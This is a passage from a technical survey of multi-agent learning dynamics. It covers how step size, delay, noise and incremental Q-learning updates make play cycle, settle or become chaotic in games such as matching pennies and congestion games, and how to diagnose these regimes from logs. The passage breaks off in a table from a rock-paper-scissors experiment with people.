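### Links that damp cycles, and links that change

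A network can also spread the effect of exploration to agents who don't explore. If only agent 1 explores in the triangle of three zero-sum games described above, its equation gains the term −Tz₁ and the other two equations stay the same. At T = 0.1, all three eigenvalues at the even mixture have real parts of about −0.033, so every small disturbance dies out. This includes disturbances that begin with agents 2 and 3, who would circle forever without their links to agent 1. Each disturbance shrinks at about a third of the rate at which agent 1 would return to the mixture on its own.

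Agents may also drop partners and find new ones as they learn. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs for ties, the even mixture is a QRE on every network, so the derivation above applies at each moment to whatever links exist, with the same D throughout. Play settles as long as T stays above ½δρ for the most connected network they form. The spectral radius is at most the largest number of links any agent has. If δ is 0.2 and no agent ever has more than four links, a T above 0.4 is enough, however the agents choose their partners.

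In most games, however, the QRE depends on the network. Each change of links then moves the point that play is approaching, so play may never settle even if it would on each network separately. If agents choose links according to their results, that choice becomes part of the learning dynamics and can itself produce a cycle. Suppose two agents each choose one of two groups and are linked whenever they choose the same one. When they are linked, the first agent gains a point and the second loses one. Choosing a group is then a game of matching pennies, and under replicator dynamics the probability of a link rises and falls forever, even if the agents play no other game. An analyst should therefore include the choice of partners among the agents' actions before testing whether play can settle.

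## Correcting for step size, delay and noise

Learning algorithms update in rounds, often use old information, and learn from the actions other agents happen to take, not from the probabilities of those actions. The smooth equations in the previous sections leave out these features, so even a correct solution can give a wrong prediction of how the program behaves.

### Small steps in matching pennies

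Multiplicative weights is the round-by-round version of replicator dynamics. After each round, an agent multiplies the weight of every action by the exponential of h times that action's payoff, then rescales the weights into probabilities. With u and v as the two agents' log-odds of showing heads, and a prime marking the next round, matching pennies becomes

u′ = u + 2h tanh(v/2)

v′ = v − 2h tanh(u/2)

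Near the equilibrium this is approximately u′ = u + hv and v′ = v − hu. Squaring and adding gives

u′² + v′² = (1 + h²)(u² + v²)

Every round therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²). At h = 0.1 the distance grows by only half a per cent per round, but it doubles in about 139 rounds, or a little over two laps. At h = 0.01 doubling takes about 13,900 rounds, or 22 laps.

The same thing happens far from the equilibrium. The level curves of the energy H are convex, so a step of any size along the tangent raises H. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) cites a proof that the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family moves away from equilibrium in zero-sum games, even if the agents use different rules or shrink their steps over time.

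How fast the steps shrink still matters. If the step in round t is 1/√t, a common choice, the distance in the linear approximation grows as √(t + 1). If the step is 1/t, the distance levels off at about 1.9 times its initial value.

### Taking turns

Now let the second agent wait until the first has moved, and respond to the new strategy:

u′ = u + hv

v′ = v − hu′

When the players take turns, u² + v² + huv is the same after every round. For any h below 2, this confines play to an ellipse. At h = 0.1, the distance from the centre varies by about 5% over a lap but doesn't grow. Taking turns therefore restores the circling of the continuous-time equations, but it doesn't make play converge.

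Bailey and colleagues prove this for gradient descent in two-agent zero-sum games where strategies can be any numbers. Multiplicative weights follows the same linear equations near the equilibrium, but farther out the tanh terms make the conservation only approximate. Bailey and colleagues also show that an agent that takes turns has bounded total regret, whatever its opponent does. The bound is the squared distance between its starting strategy and the strategy used for comparison, divided by the step size.

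Turn-taking is realistic for firms that respond to each other's latest move and is common in training pairs of neural networks, but agents who update at the same moment can't rely on it.

### Q-learning in rounds

Exploration pulls play inwards while finite steps push it outwards. With learning rate α and exploration rate T, Q-learning in matching pennies is approximately

u′ = (1 − α)u + (α/T)v

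v′ = (1 − α)v − (α/T)u

Each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − α)² + α²/T². Play settles if this is less than 1, which means

α < 2T²/(1 + T²)

This is the stability condition of Pangallo and colleagues, solved for the learning rate.

| Exploration rate T | Learning rate must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.0198 |
| 0.25 | 0.118 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 |

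The limit is so low at small T because the Boltzmann rule divides the estimates by T. At T = 0.1, a change of 0.01 in an estimate moves the log-odds by 0.1. Play settles fastest when the learning rate is half the limit, but even then a disturbance at T = 0.1 takes about 139 rounds to halve.

Other games have a similar condition. Suppose a small disturbance in the smooth dynamics shrinks at rate r and rotates at speed ω. If each round moves play by h times the smooth rate of change, play settles when h is below 2r/(r² + ω²). Equilibria that play approaches in a slow spiral therefore need the smallest steps. In Q-learning, h is α/T. In Jordan's three-agent game at T = 0.3, r is 0.05 and ω is 0.43, so the learning rate α must be below about 0.16 for play to settle, although under the smooth equations, play would converge at any learning rate.

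When an algorithm runs in rounds, an equilibrium passes the eigenvalue test if every eigenvalue of the one-round update has an absolute value below 1. It can lose stability in a fold, when an eigenvalue passes +1, or in a period doubling, when an eigenvalue passes −1 and play starts to jump from one side of the equilibrium to the other. If a complex pair of eigenvalues moves outside the unit circle, as happens here in matching pennies, the equilibrium loses stability in a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the round-by-round counterpart of a Hopf bifurcation.

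### Large steps in a congestion game

In matching pennies, even tiny steps matter because the smooth dynamics don't damp the motion. A congestion game is a potential game, so smooth learning converges and only large steps prevent convergence. Suppose a large population chooses between two routes, and the travel time on each route is proportional to its traffic. Let x be the share of agents on route 1 and b its equilibrium value. Under multiplicative weights, the log-odds of choosing route 1 fall by s(x − b) in each round.

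The effective step s is proportional to the learning rate and the number of agents, because more agents mean higher costs. A learning rule that converges in a small population can therefore fail to converge in a large one. The equilibrium attracts play as long as s is at most 2/(b(1 − b)). Above that value, so many agents leave the crowded route that the other route becomes worse.

In *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) show what happens at b = 0.4 as the step size grows. The thresholds below follow from their update rule.

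| Effective step s | Long-run play at b = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| up to 8.3 | settles with 40% on route 1 |
| 10 | alternates between 69% and 11% |
| just above 13.7 | repeats every four rounds |
| larger | chaos |
| very large | repeats every five rounds from almost every start |

In continuous time this system could not oscillate. Its state is a single number, which would have to pass through the equilibrium, where its speed is zero, to turn back. An algorithm that runs in rounds can jump over the equilibrium. Such jumps also cause the periodic and chaotic play that Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011) found in two-strategy games in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, using a discrete version of the replicator equation.

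Most proofs in this area concern Li–Yorke chaos. It requires an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and move apart again infinitely often. This set can have zero volume, so a system can be chaotic in this sense even though almost every path settles into a simple cycle. A proof of Li–Yorke chaos therefore doesn't guarantee that an observer will see irregular play.

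The form of the update affects the dynamics as much as the step size does. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024) compare three update rules in congestion games with two actions. All three approach the replicator equation as the step size shrinks.

| Rule | Behaviour with larger steps |
|---|---|
| Each action's share grows by the factor 1 + step × payoff, before rescaling | always converges |
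| Agents copy a random other agent with a probability proportional to the payoff gap | converges, becomes unstable or becomes chaotic, depending on the equilibrium |
| Multiplicative weights | always becomes unstable, and chaotic except in a balanced case |

Under the growth rule, one action can't gain on another in a single round by more than the ratio of their payoffs, however large the step. Multiplicative weights has no such bound, because the gain grows exponentially with the step size. Knowing that an algorithm's limit is the replicator equation is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour at a practical step size.

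### Adaptive learning rates

*Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) tests whether agents in the two-route game can avoid chaos by adjusting their own learning rates. The agents keep a running average of the cost difference between the routes, weighted by each round's learning rate. They take small steps when one route has clearly been better, to avoid overshooting, and large steps when the routes look alike, to find more informative situations.

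Li–Yorke chaos persists in large populations. The log-odds stay bounded while traffic swings back and forth, so the weighted cost difference averages out to zero. The agents use this average to detect problems, so they treat the routes as alike, and their learning rate approaches the highest value the rule allows.

The proof matches sequences of zeros and ones to different starting points and shows that the paths from those points separate and meet again as the sequences do. It could not use the theorem that a cycle of three rounds implies chaos, because that theorem requires the same update in every round. The result covers only learning rates that stay above some positive minimum, so it doesn't apply to rates that shrink to zero.

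### What remains predictable in chaotic play

Nobody can predict the traffic in a distant round of chaotic play, but the long-run frequencies of different traffic levels can be stable. Bielawski and colleagues describe these frequencies with an invariant measure, a probability distribution over states that one more round of learning leaves unchanged. An invariant measure is called natural if it gives the long-run frequencies for a set of starting points with positive volume. From those starting points, the long-run average of any continuous quantity over time equals its average over the measure.

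Some quantities can be calculated without knowing the distribution. The share of traffic on route 1 averages exactly b from every mixed start, so each route's cost also averages its equilibrium value. Total cost is a convex function of the share, so its average can't be lower than at equilibrium, and the excess is proportional to the variance of the share.

In the two-round cycle at s = 10, for example, the average share on route 1 is the correct 40%, but the average total cost is about 36% above the equilibrium cost. Average regret per round shrinks with time under the smooth dynamics, but here it approaches the population size times the same variance, about 0.085.

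A game can also have two natural measures, in which case the starting point determines which averages apply. Bielawski and colleagues find that a four-round and a six-round cycle coexist at s = 26 and b = 0.3868. Their numerical evidence also suggests that two separate chaotic regimes coexist at some value of s between 27 and 27.01. In such cases, an analyst must work out the basins of attraction before forecasting even an average.

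### A closed curve instead of a torus

A Neimark–Sacker bifurcation needs a pair of complex eigenvalues, so it cannot occur in a model whose state is a single number. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) adds a second variable to the congestion game, the agents' shared belief q about the risk of a rare disaster on route 1. Heavier traffic on the route raises this risk, and in each round q moves a fraction k of the way towards its current level. The log-odds of choosing route 1 now fall by s(x − b + cq), where c measures the severity of the disaster.

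More traffic on route 1 raises the belief, and a higher belief later reduces the traffic. If the belief responds strongly and quickly enough, this lagged feedback makes the equilibrium unstable through a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. The response is strong enough only if traffic changes the perceived cost of the disaster by more than a third as much as it changes the ordinary cost difference. In the paper's main example, this ratio is one half, and the response is quick enough only if k is above about 0.85. With slower beliefs, the equilibrium loses stability through period doubling, as in the ordinary game.

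After the bifurcation, successive states move around a closed curve in the plane of x and q. They never repeat if the average rotation per round is an irrational fraction of a full turn. This is the discrete-time counterpart of quasi-periodic motion on a torus, with one frequency set by the rounds and the other by the rotation around the curve. Sato and colleagues obtained the same kind of picture when they recorded where a torus crossed a fixed surface. When the average rotation locks onto a simple fraction, such as one fifth of a turn, play repeats every five rounds. Such locking persists over ranges of parameters called Arnold tongues.

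In the ordinary congestion game, a stable equilibrium attracts every mixed starting point, but here it can coexist with other attractors. At k = 0.865 and s = 14.02, Metaxas and Sapsis find a three-round cycle alongside the stable equilibrium. At s = 15.5225, the equilibrium coexists with two chaotic attractors, and the boundaries between the basins are fractal. Testing only the fixed points would miss these other outcomes, as in Paarporn's resource model.

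Chaotic play can also be temporary. When s rises past about 15.89, one chaotic attractor disappears, but paths still wander around its former location before settling. The closer s is to this value, the longer they wander. Play may therefore eventually settle even if Lyapunov exponents measured over a long run are positive.

### Old information

A delay has much the same effect as a finite step. Suppose the agents in matching pennies adjust continuously but see each other's strategies only after a delay τ. Each agent then turns back too late, and small disturbances near the equilibrium grow at a rate of about τ. Steps of size h make them grow at a rate of about h/2, because between updates the agents act on information that is on average h/2 old.

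At T = 0.1, exploration can offset a delay of only about 0.1 units. A lap takes 6.3 units, so a delay of less than 2% of a lap can keep the agents circling.

Systems with stronger damping tolerate more. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studies agents who gain by breaking a rule and an institution that punishes them. The probability of punishment rises with the share of rule-breakers, but the institution sees this share with a delay. Without the delay, the share always settles near its equilibrium. If disturbances then die out at the rate r, the equilibrium remains stable up to a delay of

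τ = π/(2r)

Beyond this critical delay, a Hopf bifurcation produces a stable limit cycle whose period at onset is four times the delay. A more decisive institution makes r larger, which lowers the critical delay. For example, suppose breaking the rule gains an agent 0.5 and punishment takes away 1. If the probability of punishment rises most steeply at a share of 50%, with a sharpness of 10 in Itkin's formula, the critical delay is 2.5, and doubling the sharpness halves it.

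Itkin also simulated 240 agents on a network and counted runs in which the share of rule-breakers swung past a set limit. Agents with fixed behaviour never crossed it. Agents who reacted directly to the current alarm level were always stable without delay, but 96% of their runs crossed the limit at delays of 8 or more. Q-learners crossed it in 66% of runs at a delay of 20, which suggests that remembering past punishment helps. But only about 42% of their runs were stable without delay, so delay doesn't account for all of their instability. Itkin also cites a class of discrete-time models in which the mixed equilibrium stays stable despite delay.

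Memory also causes delay, since it mixes recent events with older ones. In Burridge (2018), *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper*, each agent remembers the actions of its last m opponents, works out the best reply to them, and moves its strategy a fraction ε of the way towards that reply. Play settles if εm² is small and follows a stable limit cycle if it is large. In simulations with m = 100, oscillations died out at ε = 0.0005 but persisted at ε = 0.001, with a period of about 1,375 interactions.

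The square of m reflects two effects of a longer memory. Agents use information that is older on average, and they react more sharply to a small imbalance because their larger sample is less noisy.

Burridge then let agents with memories of 10 and 100 compete, and occasionally replaced a less successful agent with a copy of a more successful one. When some actions had higher stakes than others, a single long-memory agent did well at first because it estimated its opponents more accurately. Its copies multiplied until they caused a cycle. The population was then changing quickly, which made the short-memory agents' more recent information more useful. The population then fluctuated around the point where cycles begin.

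In *Unlearnable Games and “Satisficing” Decisions*, Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024) simulate Q-learners who each make a binary choice and whose payoffs depend on random pairwise interactions. Long memory helps these agents settle, while overreaction to recent rewards leads to cycles or chaos. This seems opposite to Burridge's result because a longer memory in Q-learning means a lower learning rate, and so a smaller step, whereas Burridge lengthened the memory without reducing the step. Predicting the effect of memory in a given algorithm therefore requires checking whether the step size changes with memory length.

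### Oscillations sustained by noise

The smooth equations also assume that agents respond to one another's probabilities. In practice an agent sees only an action drawn from those probabilities, heads or tails, and this randomness keeps disturbing play. If play would otherwise spiral into the equilibrium, the disturbances can keep it oscillating indefinitely.

Take Q-learning in matching pennies with T = 0.1 and α = 0.001, far below the limit of 0.0198. Each agent sees the other's coin after every round and so knows what both of its own actions would have earned. Without noise, a disturbance would shrink by a factor of e in about 1,050 rounds, and play would come to rest at one half. With noise, the variance of the log-odds settles at approximately

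4α / (T²[2 − α(1 + 1/T²)])

which is 0.21 here. Each agent's probability of heads therefore keeps moving with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The motion has a typical period of about 630 rounds, but it loses its rhythm after a lap or two. Far below the limit, a learning rate four times as high gives swings about twice as wide.

Burridge cites earlier work which found that learning from a finite sample of an opponent's moves can sustain cycles that would otherwise die out, and can also remove cycles that exist with infinitely large samples.

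Without exploration, nothing counteracts the combined effect of noise and finite steps. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that play then concentrates near pure strategies. In matching pennies, each agent almost always plays the same side of the coin before switching to the other, although the only equilibrium is to play heads and tails with equal probability.

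Noise can be useful when there are many equilibria. Garnier-Brun and colleagues find that some randomness lets their agents reach better collective decisions. It can also keep the agents drifting among equilibria, more and more slowly, so behaviour that looks settled may still be changing.

### Updating only the chosen action

The Q-learning dynamics also assume that agents revise their estimates for all actions at the same rate. The ordinary, incremental algorithm revises only the estimate for the action it has just played. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, correct for this by multiplying each expected update by the probability of the action:

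Qᵢ′ = Qᵢ + α xᵢ (rᵢ + γ maxⱼ Qⱼ − Qᵢ)

In a game with only one state, the discount factor γ cancels out of the usual approximation because it adds the same amount to every estimate. It doesn't cancel here because an agent updates some estimates more often than others.

In matching pennies with γ = 0, the correction is harmless. Each agent plays both actions equally often near the equilibrium, so learning is on average half as fast and the limit on the learning rate doubles. In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.8, the correction completely changes the outcome.

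Goll and colleagues use payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. With T = 1 and α = 0.01, the usual equations predict that both agents settle within a few hundred rounds at a QRE where they cooperate about 23% of the time. In one run of the actual algorithm, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and then cooperated almost all the time for about two million rounds. One agent then mostly defected for a while before both began to oscillate permanently. In a run that started at 0.5 and 0.48, the oscillations began after about 70,000 rounds.

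The long period of cooperation comes from an estimate that the agents hardly ever update. While both cooperate, the estimate for cooperating approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If the estimate for defecting is still near zero, an agent defects only about once in three million rounds, so it has little chance to learn that defecting brings a higher reward. Someone who watched only the agents' behaviour would conclude that they had learned to cooperate. These long periods of cooperation did not occur when the agents started with estimates of around 25, the most that either action could be worth.

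The oscillations have a related cause. Suppose the second agent mostly defects. Its estimate for cooperating is out of date, but occasional updates slowly raise it, and the agent starts to cooperate more. This raises the first agent's rewards. Because the first agent defects more often than it cooperates, its estimate for defecting rises faster, and it almost stops cooperating. The second agent's rewards then fall, which lowers its estimate for defecting, so it cooperates even more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the process repeats.

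The cycle appears through a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation at γ ≈ 0.75. Below this value, all paths in the corrected model eventually reach the QRE. At γ = 0.8, only agents who start with identical strategies reach it. The QRE is in the same place as in the usual equations, but its stability is different.

Two changes to the algorithm make it follow the usual equations again. Agents can keep their strategies fixed for a batch of rounds and then update all their estimates from the averages. Goll and colleagues report that this works well with batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds. Agents can also divide the learning rate by the action's probability, up to a set limit, so that they learn more from rarely played actions. The convergence results for Q-learning dynamics describe these modified algorithms. The results still give the resting points of the incremental algorithm, but the stability of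 those points has to be tested again with the corrected update.

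## Recognising the regime in recorded play

An analyst may have a log of play without knowing the equations behind it, or may want to check the equations against the log. Most of the tools for both tasks come from nonlinear time-series analysis, which infers how a system changes over time from a series of measurements.

If the log lists actions instead of strategies, the analyst first estimates the probabilities by counting each action in a moving window of rounds. A window of 100 rounds estimates a probability near one half with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A wider window lowers the error but flattens any cycle. If a lap takes 630 rounds, as in the noisy example of matching pennies above, a window of 100 rounds shrinks the swings by about 4%, one of 300 rounds shrinks them by a third, and one of 630 rounds removes them almost entirely.

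### From the log to a diagnosis

1. Discard the early transient, in which the agents are still moving from their starting strategies to their long-run pattern. There is no general rule for how much to discard, so repeat the analysis with twice as much removed and see whether the answer changes.
2. Plot the strategies, not only the rewards. In a zero-sum game the total reward is flat whatever the agents do. Individual rewards can mislead too. In matching pennies the first agent's expected payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1), and x and y swing a quarter of a lap apart, so the payoff goes up and down twice in every lap.
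3. Take the frequency spectrum of each probability. It breaks the series into sine waves and shows how strong each frequency is.
4. Choose a surface that play keeps crossing, and record the state each time play crosses it in one direction. In matching pennies, one could record x whenever y falls through 0.5.
5. Estimate the Lyapunov exponents, one for each dimension of the joint state.
6. Repeat all this from other starting points, sampled as described earlier, because a single run can reveal only one of several outcomes.

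The signatures below assume smooth dynamics and patterns that attract nearby play. The exponents follow the classification in *Universal quantum melting of quasiperiodic attractors in driven-dissipative cavities* (2025).

| Pattern | Spectrum | Crossings | Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | no lasting peaks | none after settling | all negative |
| Limit cycle | peaks at one frequency and its multiples | one point or a few | one zero, the rest negative |
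| Two-rhythm torus | peaks at two frequencies and their combinations | a closed curve | two zero, the rest negative |
| Chaos | a broad band, sometimes with peaks | a scattered set | at least one positive |

A limit cycle has one zero Lyapunov exponent because two nearby states on the same loop neither separate nor merge in the long run. A torus has two zero exponents because the same is true in two independent directions along its surface. The number of zeros identifies the pattern only if nearby paths converge to it. In matching pennies under replicator dynamics, for example, every path is a simple loop, but there are two zero exponents because neighbouring loops neither converge nor move apart.

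Lyapunov exponents must be interpreted differently for algorithms that take large steps. If play jumps between the same few states forever, all the exponents can be negative, as at a fixed point. When successive states trace an attracting closed curve, one exponent is zero.

### Estimating the exponents

If the learning program is available, one can run two copies from almost the same state, measure how fast the gap between them grows, and shrink the gap again before it becomes large. With only a log, one looks for two moments when the state was nearly the same and measures how fast play diverged afterwards. The two moments must be well separated in time, or the states will be close only because play has hardly moved. *Determining Lyapunov Exponents from a Time Series* (Wolf, Swift and colleagues, 1985) presented the first algorithms for estimating non-negative Lyapunov exponents from experimental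 data.

Bradley and Kantz (2015), in *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited*, warn that such estimates are sensitive to the analyst's settings, the length of the record and the noise in it. Leftover transients can also spoil the calculation, according to course notes from the University of Colorado. Marwan (2010), in *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, cites a rough rule that the record should contain between 10ᴰ and 30ᴰ states, where D is the dimension of the attractor. For D = 3, this is 1,000 to 27,000 states.

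Logs often cover only one agent. Bradley and Kantz describe how to reconstruct the joint motion from a single series by using its values at several successive delays as coordinates. The reconstruction usually needs more dimensions than the system has, and every extra dimension adds a spurious Lyapunov exponent that is hard to tell from the real ones.

In long, noise-free simulations, regular motion can be detected without estimating exponents. *Birkhoff Averages and Rotational Invariant Circles for Area-Preserving Maps* (2020) compares the averages of a quantity over two successive stretches of a path, giving little weight to the ends of each stretch. On a quasi-periodic path, the averages quickly agree to many digits. On a chaotic path, the error typically shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the length. The two kinds of path are clearly distinguishable after about 10,000 steps.

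*Distinguishing between Regular and Chaotic orbits of Flows by the Weighted Birkhoff Average* (Duignan and Meiss, 2022) extends the method to continuous time. The extended method can measure the frequencies of quasi-periodic motion to the limit of computer precision in roughly 1,000 periods. Noise, like chaos, makes the averages converge slowly, so the test is much less useful for noisy learners.

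### A series with two rhythms

Suppose a log contains the series

s(t) = cos(2πt) + cos(2π√2 t)

The quasi-periodic orbit's spectrum has two peaks, at frequencies 1 and 1.414. A record of length L can separate frequencies that differ by more than about 1/L. These differ by 0.414, so the record must last at least 2.4 units of time, and about twice that for a clear gap between the peaks. A shorter record gives one broad peak near 1.2 and looks like a single oscillation that grows and fades.

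The series can look periodic even when the peaks are separate. As in the earlier torus example, 12 cycles of the first rhythm take almost as long as 17 of the second, so the series almost repeats after 12 units. It ranges from −2 to 2, and values 12 units apart never differ by more than 0.19. A 24-unit record therefore looks like two copies of the same pattern, as it would if the second frequency were exactly 17/12 (about 1.4167).

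By the 1/L rule, it takes a record of about 408 units to rule out 17/12. A record of that length would still fit 41/29, which takes about 2,400 units to rule out. A finite record can show only that play has not repeated so far, not that a ratio is irrational.

Plotting the crossings answers the practical question sooner. Each crossing is the second rhythm's position on its circle when the first completes a lap. The first 12 points are spread around the circle, and each of the next 12 is within 11 degrees of an earlier one, so with a little noise the orbit looks like a cycle with 12 crossing points. After 41 crossings, however, no gap is wider than 11 degrees and the closed curve is visible. If the ratio were rational, the points would never fill the curve, as lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain.

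What is logged, and how often, can hide a rhythm. If the log had one entry per unit of time, it would always record the first rhythm at the same point in its cycle, so the spectrum would have a single peak, at 0.414. If the log contained the product of the two rhythms, as a payoff might, the peaks would be at 0.414 and 2.414, and neither original frequency would appear.

### Recurrence plots

With many agents, strategy space has too many dimensions to draw, but a recurrence plot can still show when play returns close to an earlier state. The plot is a square with time on both axes and a dot wherever the states at two times are within a chosen distance of each other. A line parallel to the main diagonal means that play followed nearly the same course during two different time intervals.

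*Nonlinear dynamics of superposition of wavepackets* (2020) lists the usual patterns: equally spaced diagonal lines for periodic motion, more than one set of lines for quasi-periodic motion, and short, broken lines away from the main diagonal for chaotic motion.

If the state in the two-rhythm example is the position of each rhythm on its circle, and the tolerance is 5% of the largest distance between two states, lines appear at time differences of 12, 29, 41, 58 and 70 units. The gaps between these lines alternate between 17 and 12 units, which a single cycle could not produce in a long record. But a record of 24 units contains only the line at 12.

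The appearance of a recurrence plot is weak evidence on its own. Marwan's example is the Rössler system, a standard three-variable model of chaos. About 94% of the dots lay on diagonal lines whether the motion was periodic or chaotic, because the paths were smooth and the samples close together. Even pure noise can produce long lines if the analyst reconstructs the state from delayed values. Marwan concludes that only periodic motion and uncorrelated noise can be recognised by eye with some certainty.

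### Errors and how to spot them

A slow transient can be mistaken for convergence. Its signs are swings that are smaller in the second half of the record than in the first, or strategies that still drift in one direction. Plotting the logarithm of the swing size helps, because steady decay then appears as a falling straight line and a lasting cycle as a level one. Even strategies that have stopped moving may not have converged. Goll and colleagues' agents cooperated for about two million rounds before they began to oscillate. If the strategies don't match the Boltzmann rule applied to the actual average payoffs, the agents are not at a QRE. If the program lowers its learning rate over time, one should also continue the run at a constant rate, since agents that barely update will look settled anywhere.

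Averaging over runs can hide a cycle, just as averaging over time does. If 100 runs are at random points of the same cycle, their mean swings only about a tenth as widely as each run. The mean looks flat, but the spread between runs stays wide, so plotting a few runs separately is useful.

A path that approaches a heteroclinic cycle stays near pure strategies for longer and longer periods. It can look like a limit cycle in a short record and like convergence to a pure strategy in a longer one. Its spectral peaks move to lower frequencies as the record grows. The best check is to list how long each stay lasts, though the growth may be hard to see at first. Sato and colleagues found that in one of their rock-paper-scissors games, the stays seemed to lengthen more slowly than exponentially, because each was only slightly longer than the last. Plotting log-odds shows movement that is invisible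 in a plot of probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Noise can be mistaken for chaos because it also broadens the spectrum and scatters the crossings. The physicist Eric Weeks shows crossings from a periodic experiment that scatter only because of measurement noise. A Lyapunov algorithm will not reveal the mistake. It still returns exponents for random data, but they are meaningless, according to software documentation from the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems.

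Bradley and Kantz recommend comparing the log with surrogate series. To make one, the analyst splits the log into its frequencies, shifts each by a random phase and recombines them. This keeps the spectrum but destroys any nonlinear structure. If the log is no more predictable than its surrogates, it provides little evidence of chaos. But a difference in predictability doesn't prove chaos, because a leftover trend in the log can also cause one.

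Someone who can rerun the program can test this more directly by repeating the run with the same random numbers and a slightly different starting state. If the two runs come together, the irregularity came from the noise. If they keep separating, learning itself amplifies small differences. Lowering the learning rate helps identify noise-sustained oscillations, because they shrink while a limit cycle of the smooth dynamics keeps its size.

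**Too wide a tolerance adds lines where the state returns only roughly.** In the two-rhythm example, raising the tolerance from 5% to 10% adds such lines at 5, 17 and 24 units. *Deep learning for classifying dynamical states from time series via recurrence plots* (2025) notes that an even wider tolerance makes the plot so dense that it hides the diagonal lines. Halving the tolerance is a simple check, because the lines of an exact cycle remain. *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026) gives 2–5% as the typical share of the plot that the dots fill. But the tolerance can't be arbitrarily small in noisy data. Marwan cites a rule that it should exceed five times the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

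### Training runs with neural networks

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi apply these tools to practical learning algorithms in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026; first version December 2025). Their main test case is independent deep Q-networks, where each agent trains its own neural network to estimate the value of its actions.

Pairs of agents played the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Stag Hunt and Chicken. In Chicken, each agent does better by standing firm only if the other gives way. In a larger task called Simple Spread, three agents had to cover separate landmarks without colliding.

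Rudd-Jones and colleagues used eight random seeds and discarded the early part of each run. They measured the overall spread of the agents' parameters and estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent from pairs of similar states. They give 8% as an example of a target share of dots in the recurrence plots. They also estimated the correlation dimension, which measures how quickly the number of neighbouring states grows with distance. The dimension is 0 for a fixed point, 1 for a loop, 2 for a two-rhythm torus and often a fraction for a chaotic attractor.

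| Task | Spread | Largest exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.102 | about 0 | 0.438 |
| Matching pennies | 2.351 | 0.039 | 1.154 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.553 | about 0 | 0.628 |
| Chicken | 0.118 | about 0 | 0.760 |
| Simple Spread | 0.956 | about 0 | 0.441 |

The clearest result is that play kept moving in matching pennies but mostly settled near mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. This broadly agrees with the replicator dynamics. Ordinary Q-learning and a policy-gradient method also followed the replicator paths when their learning rates were small. The deep networks departed from these paths in places. In matching pennies, for example, their cycles widened.

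The finer distinctions are less secure. Rudd-Jones and colleagues treat a positive exponent and a fractional dimension above 1 as signs of chaos. Matching pennies has both, but they interpret its play as cycling, partly because the recurrence plot has regularly spaced diagonals. This is plausible, since random updates can drive similar states apart even on an ordinary cycle, but the exponent doesn't support it. They also describe play in the prisoner's dilemma as a fixed point and play in Simple Spread as an oscillation sustained by noise, although the two have almost the same exponent and dimension.

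They also varied the discount factor and the final value of ε in matching pennies. The agents chose a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one that looked best. Play settled when ε fell to zero by the end of training, but small positive final values produced cycles. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a final ε of 0.05, the recurrence plot showed a clear cycle. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a final ε of 0.4, it showed almost pure noise. They saw the beginnings of chaos with a discount factor of 0.99 and a final ε of 0.4, but by Marwan's standard a recurrence plot alone can't establish chaos.

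Noise also makes a diagnosis approximate, because agents that keep making random updates never come to rest exactly or follow an exact torus. At best, the probability of finding them in each region of strategy space stops changing. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may depend on how much of the run they discard, the number of dimensions and how they reduce it. They do not guarantee that a given algorithm will produce a given pattern.

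Having too little data is another obstacle. The recurrence plots cover about 14,000 updates. By the rule Marwan cites, this is enough to estimate exponents on an attractor of three or four dimensions at most. A ten-dimensional attractor would need at least ten billion states. Projecting the record onto two or three dimensions makes it easier to plot but can make distant states look close together.

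Different sets of neural network weights can produce the same behaviour. An agent's weights may therefore keep drifting after its behaviour has settled, or may not return to earlier values when its behaviour does. Logging each agent's action probabilities in a fixed set of test situations is safer than logging its weights.

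## Testing the predictions on people, language models and pricing software

Although neither people nor language models were designed to follow replicator or best-response dynamics, the theory still applies to them if they drift, by any mechanism, towards actions that currently do well. The payoffs should then determine whether play cycles or settles, and the direction of any cycle.

### Eight people in continuous time

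In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) had students play in groups of eight for three minutes at a time. Each player chose a mixture of rock, paper and scissors by clicking on a triangle, and earned a payoff that depended on the average mixture of the others. The triangle's colours showed what every possible mixture would currently earn. Players didn't need to remember or calculate much, so the set-up was close to what best-response dynamics assume.

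The main comparison was between an unstable game and a stable one. Each cell gives the payoff to the player choosing the row, first in the unstable game and then in the stable one.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60 / 36 | 0 / 24 | 66 / 66 |
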